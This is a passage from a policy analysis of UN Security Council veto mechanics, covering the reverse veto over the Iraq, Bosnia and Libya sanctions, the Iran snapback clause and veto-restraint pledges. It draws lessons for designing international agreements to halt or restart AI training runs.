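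The simplest protection is to give the inspectorate no end date, so that the accused country would need the other country's consent to end the inspections. If the parties insist on a fixed term, it should be long, and renewal should not fall just before or after a major finding. Renewal should also come months before expiry, because experienced inspectors may otherwise start looking for other jobs, as the Mechanism's staff did in 2016.

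These protections could make governments less willing to join. Russia helped create the Mechanism when its consent lasted only a year, and it might have refused to support a permanent one. An inspectorate without an end date still needs access, and a country that can't close it can refuse visas or keep inspectors out of a building, as Syria did to the OPCW's team.

Another approach is to make permission to train expire together with the inspectorate. A country that blocked renewal would then lose its own right to do large training runs. In the chip design by Aarne and Petrie, the rules on the chips could expire on the same date, so the hardware would enforce the loss of that right. Without such hardware, a country could let the inspections lapse and keep training, and the other country would have to decide whether to do the same.

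The successors to the Mechanism and the North Korea panel suggest that monitoring can resume elsewhere after a veto. But the OPCW, which took over the Mechanism's work, already had laboratories, a budget and nearly every country as a member. AI has no comparable organisation. Willing states could pool their intelligence, as the North Korea team does, but they would be observing a rival's data centres from outside, and the rival would have little reason to accept their findings.

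## The reverse veto over lifting sanctions and authorizations

The Security Council needs a new resolution to end a measure that has no end date. If one permanent member votes against that resolution, the measure continues, even if the other fourteen members want to end it. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this power the reverse veto in his 1993 article *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*, published in the American Journal of International Law.

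A reverse veto stops the Council from ending a decision it has already made, rather than from making a new one. Every UN member must still obey that decision, even if the Council might no longer make it. A government that supported sanctions to reverse an invasion may have to enforce them years later for a purpose it never accepted.

One way to avoid the reverse veto would be to treat a measure as over once it has achieved its purpose. Britain did this in December 1979, when it lifted its sanctions on Southern Rhodesia the same day the rebel government handed power to a British governor, without waiting for the Council. African states and the Soviet Union objected that only the Council could end the sanctions, which it did nine days later. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, reports Caron's conclusion that resolutions do not expire by themselves unless they contain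 a provision for it.

Caron's remedy was for the original resolution to include a separate voting rule for ending the measure. For example, the Council could impose sanctions on the condition that any eleven of its fifteen members could lift them. The permanent members would give up their reverse veto in advance, and the elected members would gain influence. The high threshold would still protect the sanctions from a small shift in opinion.

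Galbraith argues that such clauses are lawful if they protect against arbitrary use, and that they can make a resolution easier to adopt. A hesitant permanent member has less reason to veto a measure if it knows the measure can be ended without the consent of every other permanent member. Russia and China did not have that assurance when they allowed the 2011 intervention in Libya.

### The conditions for Iraq

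On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq to make it withdraw. A US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out in February 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and attached new conditions to it.

Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set separate terms for the bans on Iraq's imports and exports. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on exports to Iraq every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including whether it had carried out all relevant resolutions. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's own exports, mainly oil, would end once Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, accepted monitoring and met the terms on compensation for the invasion. Paragraph 22's test was much more specific, but the Council still had to agree that Iraq had met it, and any permanent member could block that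 agreement.

The United States and Britain soon added a condition that was not in the resolution. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power. British Prime Minister John Major said Britain would veto any resolution that weakened them during that time. The resolution left the judgement to the Council, so no other member could use its text to change this position.

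By early 1995 the permanent members openly disagreed about when to lift sanctions on Iraq. Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, reports that Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22, while the United States and Britain insisted that it first comply with all relevant resolutions. They counted among these Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which set no precise test for compliance. American officials did not think the Iraqi government could survive if it ended its repression, so meeting their demands would have put the government at risk of falling.

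Both camps had interests at stake. France and Russia were already discussing new oil fields with Iraq, which also owed Russia large debts. Any concession would have exposed the US administration to attack from a Republican Congress. Graham-Brown adds that the United States was willing to maintain the sanctions even if it was obviously "moving the goalposts".

The United States nevertheless had good reason to distrust Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN weapons inspectors, was still questioning Iraq's declarations about biological and chemical weapons. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The next month, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted loading biological agents into bombs and missiles. If the Council had allowed free oil exports at the start of that year, it would have rewarded a false declaration.

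The new condition also weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, by then secretary of state, said the United States did not agree with lifting sanctions if Iraq complied only on weapons. In October 1998 the Council offered a comprehensive review but would not promise to end the oil embargo if Iraq passed. Iraq then stopped working with the inspectors. US investigators sent after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The embargo had continued after most of the weapons were gone, although Iraq's concealment made that hard to establish at the time.

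In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq "cooperated in all respects" with a new team of inspectors. GICJ, a Geneva human rights group, argues that such wording turned the assessment of Iraq's compliance into a political decision. The suspension would also have lasted only 120 days at a time, and any permanent member could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing a renewal. Iraq rejected the offer.

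No veto cast between 1991 and 2003 blocked a draft to lift the embargo. The United States and Britain had made clear that they opposed lifting it, so a draft would have had no chance.

### Food, holds and the death toll

The embargo did not cover medicine, and the Council soon exempted food too, but Iraq needed oil revenue to buy them. Iraq turned down the Council's first offer of limited oil sales in 1991. In May 1996 it accepted a later version, the oil-for-food programme. The UN controlled the revenue, part of which paid for civilian goods and part for compensation to victims of the invasion.

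By the embargo's tenth anniversary in August 2000, the programme had distributed goods worth more than $4.5 billion, according to the Jesuit magazine America. Deliveries grew after the Council removed the limit on oil sales, and totalled about $31 billion by the time the programme ended in 2003. An independent inquiry led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker later found that Saddam's government had taken about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks.

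All fifteen Council members sat on the Iraq sanctions committee, which decided by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold. The United States placed most of the holds, usually because it thought the goods could have military uses. The goods held included water pumps, chemicals and electrical equipment. By mid-2002 contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold. In May of that year the Council changed the default so that civilian goods could go to Iraq without the committee's approval unless they were on a list of items with possible military uses.

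Estimates of how many people died because of the sanctions should be treated with caution. Like many critics, the magazine America attributed hundreds of thousands of child deaths to the sanctions in 2000. One source for such figures was a 1995 letter in the medical journal The Lancet, which estimated 567,000 child deaths. One of its two authors later reported that repeat interviews had failed to confirm many of them. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and Iraq's government found that child mortality had more than doubled in the parts of Iraq under Saddam's control.

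Surveys after 2003 found no sustained rise of that kind. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data. The embargo still did serious harm. Incomes collapsed and many children were malnourished. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Iraq resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000.

Governments also began to ignore parts of the sanctions. The Nation's *Chokehold on the World* described how air travel to Iraq had resumed and international support for the sanctions was eroding rapidly a decade after they began.

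The main sanctions ended only after the United States and Britain had overthrown Saddam. The two occupying powers then wanted to sell Iraqi oil, which gave Russia leverage because it could veto a resolution lifting the sanctions. Russia had argued for years for lifting the embargo, but it now said that inspectors must first confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons. It dropped this demand, and on 22 May 2003 the Council ended the civilian trade sanctions with 14 votes in favour and Syria absent. The Council removed most of the remaining restrictions in December 2010 (Associated Press, 2010).

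### The authorization to use force

The reverse veto also protected the authorization for the 1991 war from repeal. On 29 November 1990 the Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to enforce its demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, to enforce later relevant resolutions, and to restore peace in the area. The authorization had no end date, and the Council did not repeal it when declaring a formal ceasefire in April 1991.

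In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, relying on the Council's 1990 authorization to use force. They argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended that authorization, and that a serious breach of the ceasefire's terms revived it. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a final opportunity to comply.

France, Russia and China rejected this reading. They had voted for the November resolution on the understanding that it did not automatically permit war. Opponents also argued that the 1990 authorization was for freeing Kuwait, and that only the Council could decide whether a breach of the ceasefire justified force. In September 2004 Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the invasion illegal.

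The United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution in early 2003. They withdrew their draft on 17 March because they were short of nine votes and France had announced that it would vote against it. The threat of a French veto kept the Council from approving the war but could not cancel the older resolution. As Galbraith points out, the American reverse veto had protected the Gulf War resolutions from repeal. This did not make the American interpretation of them correct, but Washington could still rely on that interpretation because the resolutions remained in force.

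### Bosnia and Libya

On 25 September 1991 the Council unanimously banned arms deliveries to Yugoslavia, where Croatia was fighting for independence. The ban had no end date, and it continued to apply to the new states as the country broke up. When war reached Bosnia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces had heavy weapons from the former Yugoslav army. The Bosnian government had far fewer, so the embargo mainly hurt its side.

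In June 1993 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution to exempt the Bosnian government from the arms embargo. Six members, including the United States, voted for it, nine abstained and none voted against, so it fell three votes short. Britain and France had peacekeepers in Bosnia and feared that more weapons would endanger them. They and Russia could have vetoed the draft if it had found more support. An open-ended measure can therefore survive without a veto if too few members are willing to end it.

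The United States stopped helping to enforce the embargo in November 1994. A year later, after the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia agreed to peace at Dayton, Ohio, the Council decided to lift the embargo in stages over 180 days, starting when the Secretary-General reported that all three had signed the agreement. A member that changed its mind during those months would have needed a new resolution to keep the embargo.

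The Council suspended its sanctions on Libya automatically, then voted on lifting them. It had banned flights and arms sales in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. In June 1998 African governments announced that they would stop observing the flight ban unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both accepted that August, and the Council agreed to suspend the sanctions as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived in the Netherlands. They arrived on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect the same day.

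Lifting the sanctions permanently took another four years and a new resolution. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. France then threatened to veto the resolution because the families of 170 people killed in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner had received much less. Britain postponed the vote until those families reached an outline agreement with Libya. On 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions with thirteen votes in favour and France and the United States abstaining. France had used the threat of a reverse veto to help settle a separate claim, and the delay did Libya little harm because the sanctions were already suspended.

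### Time limits and their price

Iraq's experience led several governments to demand end dates for new sanctions. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. They signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo expired in May 2001 without a vote to lift it.

The permanent members could not agree to make time limits on sanctions a general rule. *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon, 2014) describes a Council working group that tried to do so from 2001 to 2003 and failed. France wanted a time limit on all sanctions. The United States wanted sanctions to last until the target changed its policy, and both it and Britain feared that a target would comply less if it expected the sanctions to end. China, France and Russia answered that the Council could extend sanctions if the target did not comply. The opponents' other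 main concern was that a permanent member can veto an extension.

| How the Council writes the measure | What happens without a further decision | Who can bring that about |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | It continues | Any permanent member, or any seven members |
| Fixed term | It ends on the set date | Any permanent member, or any seven members |
| Ends when a named official reports that a condition is met | It continues until the report, then ends | The official, within the terms of the condition |
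| Eleven of fifteen can end it, with no veto | It continues | Any five members |

The sanctions on Mali had a fixed term, so a single veto was enough to end them in August 2023. The Council had imposed travel bans and asset freezes to protect a peace agreement. Thirteen members voted to renew them for another year and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended the next day. Mali's military government had asked for them to end, although the peace agreement was in trouble.

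End dates also do not guarantee that sanctions end promptly. Liberia was under one set of UN sanctions or another from 1992 to 2016. The last set supported a peace agreement reached in 2003. Boon notes that the Council renewed it in December 2013, although most observers thought it had achieved its original aims. By then the Council was using the sanctions to encourage better government.

According to Boon, sanctions in civil wars now most often have twelve-month terms, while sanctions over terrorism and nuclear weapons tend to have no end date. The Council thus accepts the risk of losing a measure mainly when its permanent members have less at stake.

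### Syria in 2025

In November 2025 the Council had to decide whether to lift sanctions on Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's interim president. He had been on its terrorism list since 2013 as leader of a group associated with al-Qaeda. In late 2024 he led the offensive that overthrew Assad, and he took office in January 2025. The travel ban and asset freeze against him had no end date.

A committee of all fifteen Council members normally handles requests to remove a name from the sanctions list, and any member can block one. The United States instead took the matter to the full Council, where only the five permanent members can each block a decision alone. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), the United States first proposed exemptions for Syria's reconstruction and for the disposal of weapons, but dropped them after other members questioned the wording and the risk of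 diversion.

Of the permanent members, China was the most reluctant to remove al-Sharaa's name from the sanctions list. Some of the foreign fighters in Syria belong to the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, which China considers a terrorist organisation, and the Syrian army had reportedly absorbed some foreign fighters. China wanted the removal to last only for a set period, after which the Council could review it. If his name had then returned to the list automatically unless the Council voted to extend the removal, China could have restored the sanctions by vetoing the extension.

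The United States added some language on foreign fighters but not the time limit. On 6 November the Council removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the sanctions list, with 14 votes in favour and China abstaining (United Nations, 2025). JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts resolution removing Syria transitional president from sanctions measures* reported China's complaint that the sponsor had forced a decision despite large differences among members. China could have vetoed the resolution but chose not to, perhaps because a veto would have meant opposing fourteen members and a new Syrian government whose cooperation it wanted against the fighters.

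### A halt that suits one side

If an AI halt had no end date, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party would have a reverse veto over the restart. The embargo on Iraq did relatively little harm to the United States, but a country that blocked a restart would also be keeping its own training stopped. It would therefore have some reason to agree to a restart, though a halt may hurt some countries more than others.

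Suppose the halt begins when American systems are a year ahead, and it bans large training runs but not building chip factories. China could use the time to catch up in chips and refuse a restart until it had done so. The United States might also want to prolong the halt, to freeze its lead, if American companies were earning large profits from models they had already trained. Either government could say that the systems were not yet safe, and it might be right. Outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from self-interest, as they did with the American position on Iraq in 1995.

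A vague condition such as "sufficient progress on safety" would make this easier. The blocking country could accept one set of test results and then ask for another, or demand an unrelated concession, as France did over the airliner. If the other country expected a refusal whatever the results, it would have less reason to pay for safety research and more reason to train in secret or leave the agreement.

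The parties could limit this power by agreeing on the tests before the halt begins and naming a technical body to report the results. Training would then resume a set number of days after a positive report, unless the parties jointly decided to prolong the halt. A similar clause tied to the weapons inspectors' reports would not have lifted the ban on Iraqi oil exports in early 1995, because Ekeus had not yet accepted Iraq's declarations. But if the tests missed a danger that one country had noticed, that country could not keep the halt in place alone.

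## The Iran snapback and its reversed default

In 2015 the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran and set up a way to restore them, known as snapback. Restoring sanctions would ordinarily have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under snapback, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

The relief was part of a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, that Iran made with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% or so used in weapons, and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The sanctions ended the following January, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

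The old sanctions had no end date, so each Western permanent member could have used a reverse veto to keep them. Snapback let these countries grant relief while keeping a way to withdraw it.

### How the clause works

Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution set out the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments. A thirty-day period begins.
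2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft before the thirty days are up.
4. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues. If it does not, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

| Vote on keeping the sanctions lifted | Result |
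|---|---|
| At least nine in favour, no permanent member against | Relief continues |
| At least nine in favour, a permanent member against | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine in favour | Sanctions return |
| No vote within thirty days | Sanctions return |

Suppose France accuses Iran, and Russia wants to protect it. To continue the sanctions relief, Russia needs nine votes and no veto from France, Britain or the United States. Russia's own veto would only help bring the sanctions back. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that an accuser with a veto can submit the draft resolution itself and then veto it. This would restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen members wanted the relief to continue.

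The clause therefore gives the accuser the advantage that a veto normally gives the accused state's allies. It also sets no standard of proof, and the accuser needs only to believe that a serious breach has occurred. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the countries involved, but it did not have to find that Iran had broken the deal.

This power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when resolution 2231 would terminate and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not terminate if snapback had already restored the sanctions.

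### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran started exceeding the enrichment limits about a year later. On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that would otherwise end in October. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the draft. Six days later the United States gave notice under the snapback clause.

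Other Council members disputed the United States' right to start snapback, and thirteen of the fifteen opposed the move. In a legal argument that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated, the United States claimed a "fixed right" to start it because resolution 2231 identified the country as a participant. It argued that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change a Council resolution. Britain, France and Germany held that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and Trump's 2018 order had announced that the United States was "ceasing" its participation.

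The American reading had some basis in the text, since paragraph 10 lists the participants by name and the resolution contains no procedure for removing one. But accepting that reading would have let a government abandon its own commitments and still punish Iran for breaking the same deal.

Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency in August, declined to act because the members disagreed. Nobody submitted the draft resolution. On 19 September, the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. If its notice was valid, this was correct, because the sanctions return even without a vote. Secretary-General Guterres said he could not proceed while it was uncertain whether the process had begun. The UN did not revive the sanctions committee, and almost every other government carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

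### The notice of August 2025

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, then withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August. They had never left the deal, so the main objection of 2020 did not apply to them. They also had little time left, because thirty days had to pass before the resolution terminated on 18 October.

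On 8 September South Korea, as Council president, submitted the draft to continue the relief, according to Security Council Report (2025). When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the UN record. South Korea had submitted the draft only because the procedure required it. The draft needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

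Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution's ten-year term by six months, to 18 April 2026, in a draft published as UN Security Council's *China and Russian Federation* (2025). The draft failed by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). That was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, so some accounts give the date as 28 September.

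The restored measures include asset freezes, a ban on arms deals and restrictions on Iran's ballistic missiles. They also require Iran to stop all uranium enrichment, so they are stricter than the deal they replaced.

### Two readings of the resolution

Russia, China and Iran hold that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025 because the snapback notice was invalid. Britain, France, Germany and most Council members answer that the notice was valid, so snapback was complete three weeks before that date and cancelled the final termination.

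Russia's procedural objection is that the three governments had not exhausted the deal's dispute process, in which a complaint goes first to a joint commission of the participants and can then go to their foreign ministers. A letter circulated by the UN (2025) argued that a referral to this process had to come first. The Europeans replied that they had started the process on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this at the time, according to a document from the UN Security Council (2025). Their opponents answer that the process was never completed.

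The other objection is that the accusers had violated the deal themselves. Russia's representative told the Council in March 2026 that the European countries and the United States had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback by doing so, according to the UN record. The Europeans had kept some missile-related sanctions that they were supposed to lift in October 2023, citing Iran's breaches as justification. France denied that it had ever violated its obligations.

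The text favours the European position. Paragraph 11 requires a notice from a participant, and the deal calls for the accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, but not to prove that every stage is over. Neither explicitly requires the accuser to have kept all its own promises. But Russia and China can appeal to the wider legal principle that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

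Their attempt to extend the resolution in September 2025 does not settle the matter either. A government can reject the notice and still ask for more time as a precaution, so the attempt was not necessarily an admission that the sanctions were about to return. The resolution names no court or other arbiter to decide between the two sides.

### A committee without a chair

The UN's own officials accepted the notice this time. They treat the sanctions as restored, a view that Russia rejected again in September 2026, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Recognition by officials was one of the main differences from 2020:

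| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave notice | United States, after leaving the deal | Britain, France and Germany, still in the deal |
| Draft to continue the relief | Nobody submitted it | South Korea submitted it |
| Vote | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
| UN officials | Took no action | Treat the sanctions as restored |
| Council members that reject the result | Nearly all | China and Russia |

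Snapback also revived the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions and is named after the resolution that created it in 2006. Like the Iraq sanctions committee, it decides by consensus, so China and Russia could each block its decisions even though they could not stop the sanctions from returning. Before the September 2025 votes, analysts had predicted that the two countries might delay choosing a chair and appointing experts.

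China and Russia held that the committee no longer existed, but they still blocked decisions inside it. By June 2026 the committee had not met, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze because nobody formally objected, although China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. Proposals that needed approval failed, including an American update to the list of sanctioned people and organisations and a set of eight experts proposed by the UN.

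The dispute spread to the Council's other work. Members normally agree on all committee chairs together, so the disagreement over Iran held up the whole list for 2026. Pakistan proposed separating the Iran committee from the others. In March and June, China and Russia blocked the monthly programme of work because it included a briefing on the committee.

The majority could still hold meetings because agenda votes are procedural. It won such votes in March, June, September and October, each time by 11 to 2 with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. But the American and Colombian presidencies could not get the committee to approve the reports they drafted for the March and June briefings.

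Unlike the committee, the panel of experts had a fixed term, so its mandate ended when Russia and China vetoed its renewal on 17 September 2026 (again 11–2–2). According to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, the members had never approved any experts, so the panel had not started work. The Russian ambassador said the draft had no legal basis. The American representative said the experts would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners.

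Russia had a direct interest in the matter, as it did when it closed the North Korea panel. According to VOA, the United States accuses Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the United States also accuses Russia of supplying fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The Iran panel would have been responsible for checking these claims, which come from a government at war with Iran.

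On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not explain how it would work. Nearly four weeks later, France told the Council that it and its partners were still looking for ways to document violations, according to the news site El Balad. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reported that the G7 countries promised again in November to enforce the restored sanctions.

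### What snapback achieved

The clause achieved its immediate legal purpose, because the two permanent members that opposed the return of the sanctions could not veto it. The European Union reimposed its own economic sanctions within two days, and governments that wanted to act against Iran now had a UN obligation to cite.

But Russia and China were also the powers whose compliance mattered most, because China was the main buyer of Iranian oil and Russia was a military partner. The United States had imposed its own heavy sanctions since 2018, so the countries most willing to obey the UN measures had relatively little trade left to cut.

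The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is harder to judge. Snapback may have worked better as a threat than it did once carried out. Twelve days after the European notice, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on restoring inspections. In October, after the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said the agreement could no longer be the basis for cooperation. Iran had also suffered air strikes in June and wanted guarantees against further attacks, so the sanctions were probably not the only reason for this change.

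In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that his inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Remote monitoring had shown no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites. The following month Iran, Russia and China said jointly that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power plant since February.

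### An automatic halt for AI

Suppose the United States and China permit large training runs under an agreement with a similar clause. Either country can report a serious breach or danger, and training must stop after thirty days unless both vote to continue. Neither could use a veto to protect its own companies. Each could also halt the other's work just by stating that it believed there was a serious breach or danger, much as the European governments could restore sanctions by stating their belief. If the halt applied to both countries, the accuser's own losses would discourage false alarms, unless the accuser stood to gain from a pause.

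The agreement would also have to settle who can give notice. The 2020 dispute arose because the resolution listed the participants but did not specify what happened when one left. In a system based on signed rules for AI chips, like the one Aarne and Petrie propose, giving notice would require a working key. The chips could check whether a notice carried a valid signature, but not whether the sender had kept its own promises or tried other remedies first. If a country that had left still held a working key, it could trigger a halt that everyone else considered illegal. When a country left, the parties would need to cancel its key by a procedure it could not block.

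Without such hardware, the halt would be automatic only in law. A government that rejected the notice could tell its companies to carry on, just as Russia and China continue to deal with Iran.

Monitors would be most useful in that situation, which is a reason to have them working before anyone gives notice. The Iran committee had been inactive for almost ten years when the sanctions returned, so reviving it required the cooperation of the two members most opposed to it. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem if it operated while training was permitted, and if its chair and staff kept their posts until the parties agreed on replacements.

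Thirty days may also be too long. A company could use the time to finish a training run or to copy the model to a site the inspectors don't know about. The parties could instead suspend the disputed run as soon as they received the notice, and use the thirty days to decide whether it should resume.

An end date like resolution 2231's would add pressure to use the clause. As October 2025 approached, the European governments had to choose between restoring the sanctions and losing the power to do so. A country with a similar right over AI training might trigger a halt in the last weeks before the right expired, on evidence it would otherwise have wanted to examine for longer.

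## Promises and rules to restrain the veto

Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so most critics of the veto have tried to change how those members use it. Governments now have four instruments for doing so. The French-Mexican declaration and the Code of Conduct are voluntary promises of restraint in cases of mass atrocity. Resolution 76/262 requires the General Assembly to debate each veto. Since 1945, Article 27(3) of the Charter has obliged some Council members to abstain, though they rarely do.

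| Instrument | Trigger | Duty | Who judges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-Mexican declaration (2015) | Genocide, crimes against humanity or large-scale war crimes | Permanent members would refrain from using the veto | Nobody named | No penalty for a veto |
| Code of Conduct (2015) | A "credible" draft to prevent or end such crimes | Signatories do not vote against it | Each signatory | No penalty for a vote against |
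| Resolution 76/262 (2022) | Any veto | The General Assembly meets within ten working days | No judgement needed | A debate, but the veto stands |
| Article 27(3) (1945) | Certain votes on a dispute | Parties to the dispute abstain | Nobody named | In practice, their votes count |

### Earlier proposals

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because it expected a veto from Russia and possibly China. That November, policy planners at the French foreign ministry recommended that the permanent members agree to use the veto more responsibly. Jeangène Vilmer (2018), in *The Responsibility Not to Veto*, reports that the planners preferred a political declaration because amending the Charter would be legally difficult. They wanted France and Britain to write the declaration together and present it to the other three permanent members.

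A commission set up by Canada made a similar proposal in December 2001. It asked the permanent members not to veto military intervention to protect civilians if a majority of the Council supported it, except where their "vital state interests" were involved. Each member would presumably have defined its own vital interests, so Russia could have claimed an exception for Syria and the United States for Israel. At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, but they left out any mention of restraint in using the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

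In May 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland put a draft resolution to the General Assembly. It called on permanent members to explain their vetoes to all UN members and not to block action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. According to Security Council Report, the UN's chief lawyer advised that the draft would need a two-thirds majority. The permanent members strongly opposed the draft, and some other governments feared it would distract from their efforts to change the Council's membership. The five sponsors withdrew it.

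### The two atrocity pledges

States that sign France and Mexico's *Political statement on the suspension of the veto* (2015) support a French proposal for a "collective and voluntary agreement" among the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The five have never made such an agreement. France committed itself separately, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Dislikes French Appeal to Limit Use of UN Veto* (2015) noted that none of the other four had joined the initiative.

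The Code of Conduct came from a group of states that continued the work of the five sponsors of 2012. Liechtenstein (2015) sent it to the Secretary-General after its launch that October. Both permanent and elected members of the Council can sign it. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution for timely and decisive action to end or prevent atrocities.

Signatories of the Code can still abstain. Britain, which has signed it, abstained on three of the Gaza drafts that the United States vetoed. If seven members abstained on a draft, it would fail for lack of votes without anyone breaking the promise.

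Britain made the word "credible" a condition of its support, perhaps because it feared drafts that used atrocities as a pretext for another political aim. The concern is reasonable, but the word also gives a reluctant signatory an excuse to vote against a draft. The United States has not signed the Code, but if it had, it could have argued that a Gaza ceasefire draft was not credible because it did not condemn Hamas.

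*Calls to waive veto in cases of atrocities* (Emch, 2015) reports that more than 75 countries supported the declaration and 53 supported the Code in October 2015. By March 2026 the declaration had 107 supporters, with France the only permanent member among them. The Code had 130, plus two UN observers, the Holy See and Palestine. France and Britain were the only permanent members to support it.

The declaration had 104 supporters in July 2022, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *List of Supporters of the Political Declaration on Suspension of Veto* (2022). It gained only three more before another 21 joined within a few months. Eleven of the 21 were African states whose support France announced at a summit in Kenya in May, as Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto* (2026) reported. In September, almost 27 years after the French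 planners had suggested a joint text, Britain became the second permanent member to join, according to Fakti.bg's *Mexico and France want an end to the veto on mass atrocities* (2026).

The total of 128 is one short of two thirds of the UN's members. Reaching two thirds would not bind China, Russia or the United States. Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes* reports that officials hope to make a veto during such emergencies politically harder.

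### A debate after every veto

Liechtenstein and its partners avoided having to judge atrocities by writing a rule that covers every veto. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus as resolution 76/262 on 26 April 2022. The Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution invites the Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and lets the member that cast the veto speak first.

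France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. Two months earlier, Russia had vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, so they may have seen the Assembly's resolution as a way to draw attention to that veto. They also had little to lose, because France and Britain had not used the veto since 1989, and many American vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already discussed often.

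The resolution does not oblige a permanent member to explain its veto, but by March 2026 every member that had cast one had spoken in the debate that followed. The Assembly can respond with a recommendation, but the vetoed draft remains defeated.

### How the duty to abstain fell out of use

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and on some decisions about settling disputes through regional organisations. The rule applies to elected and permanent members alike, but not to procedural votes or decisions under Chapter VII.

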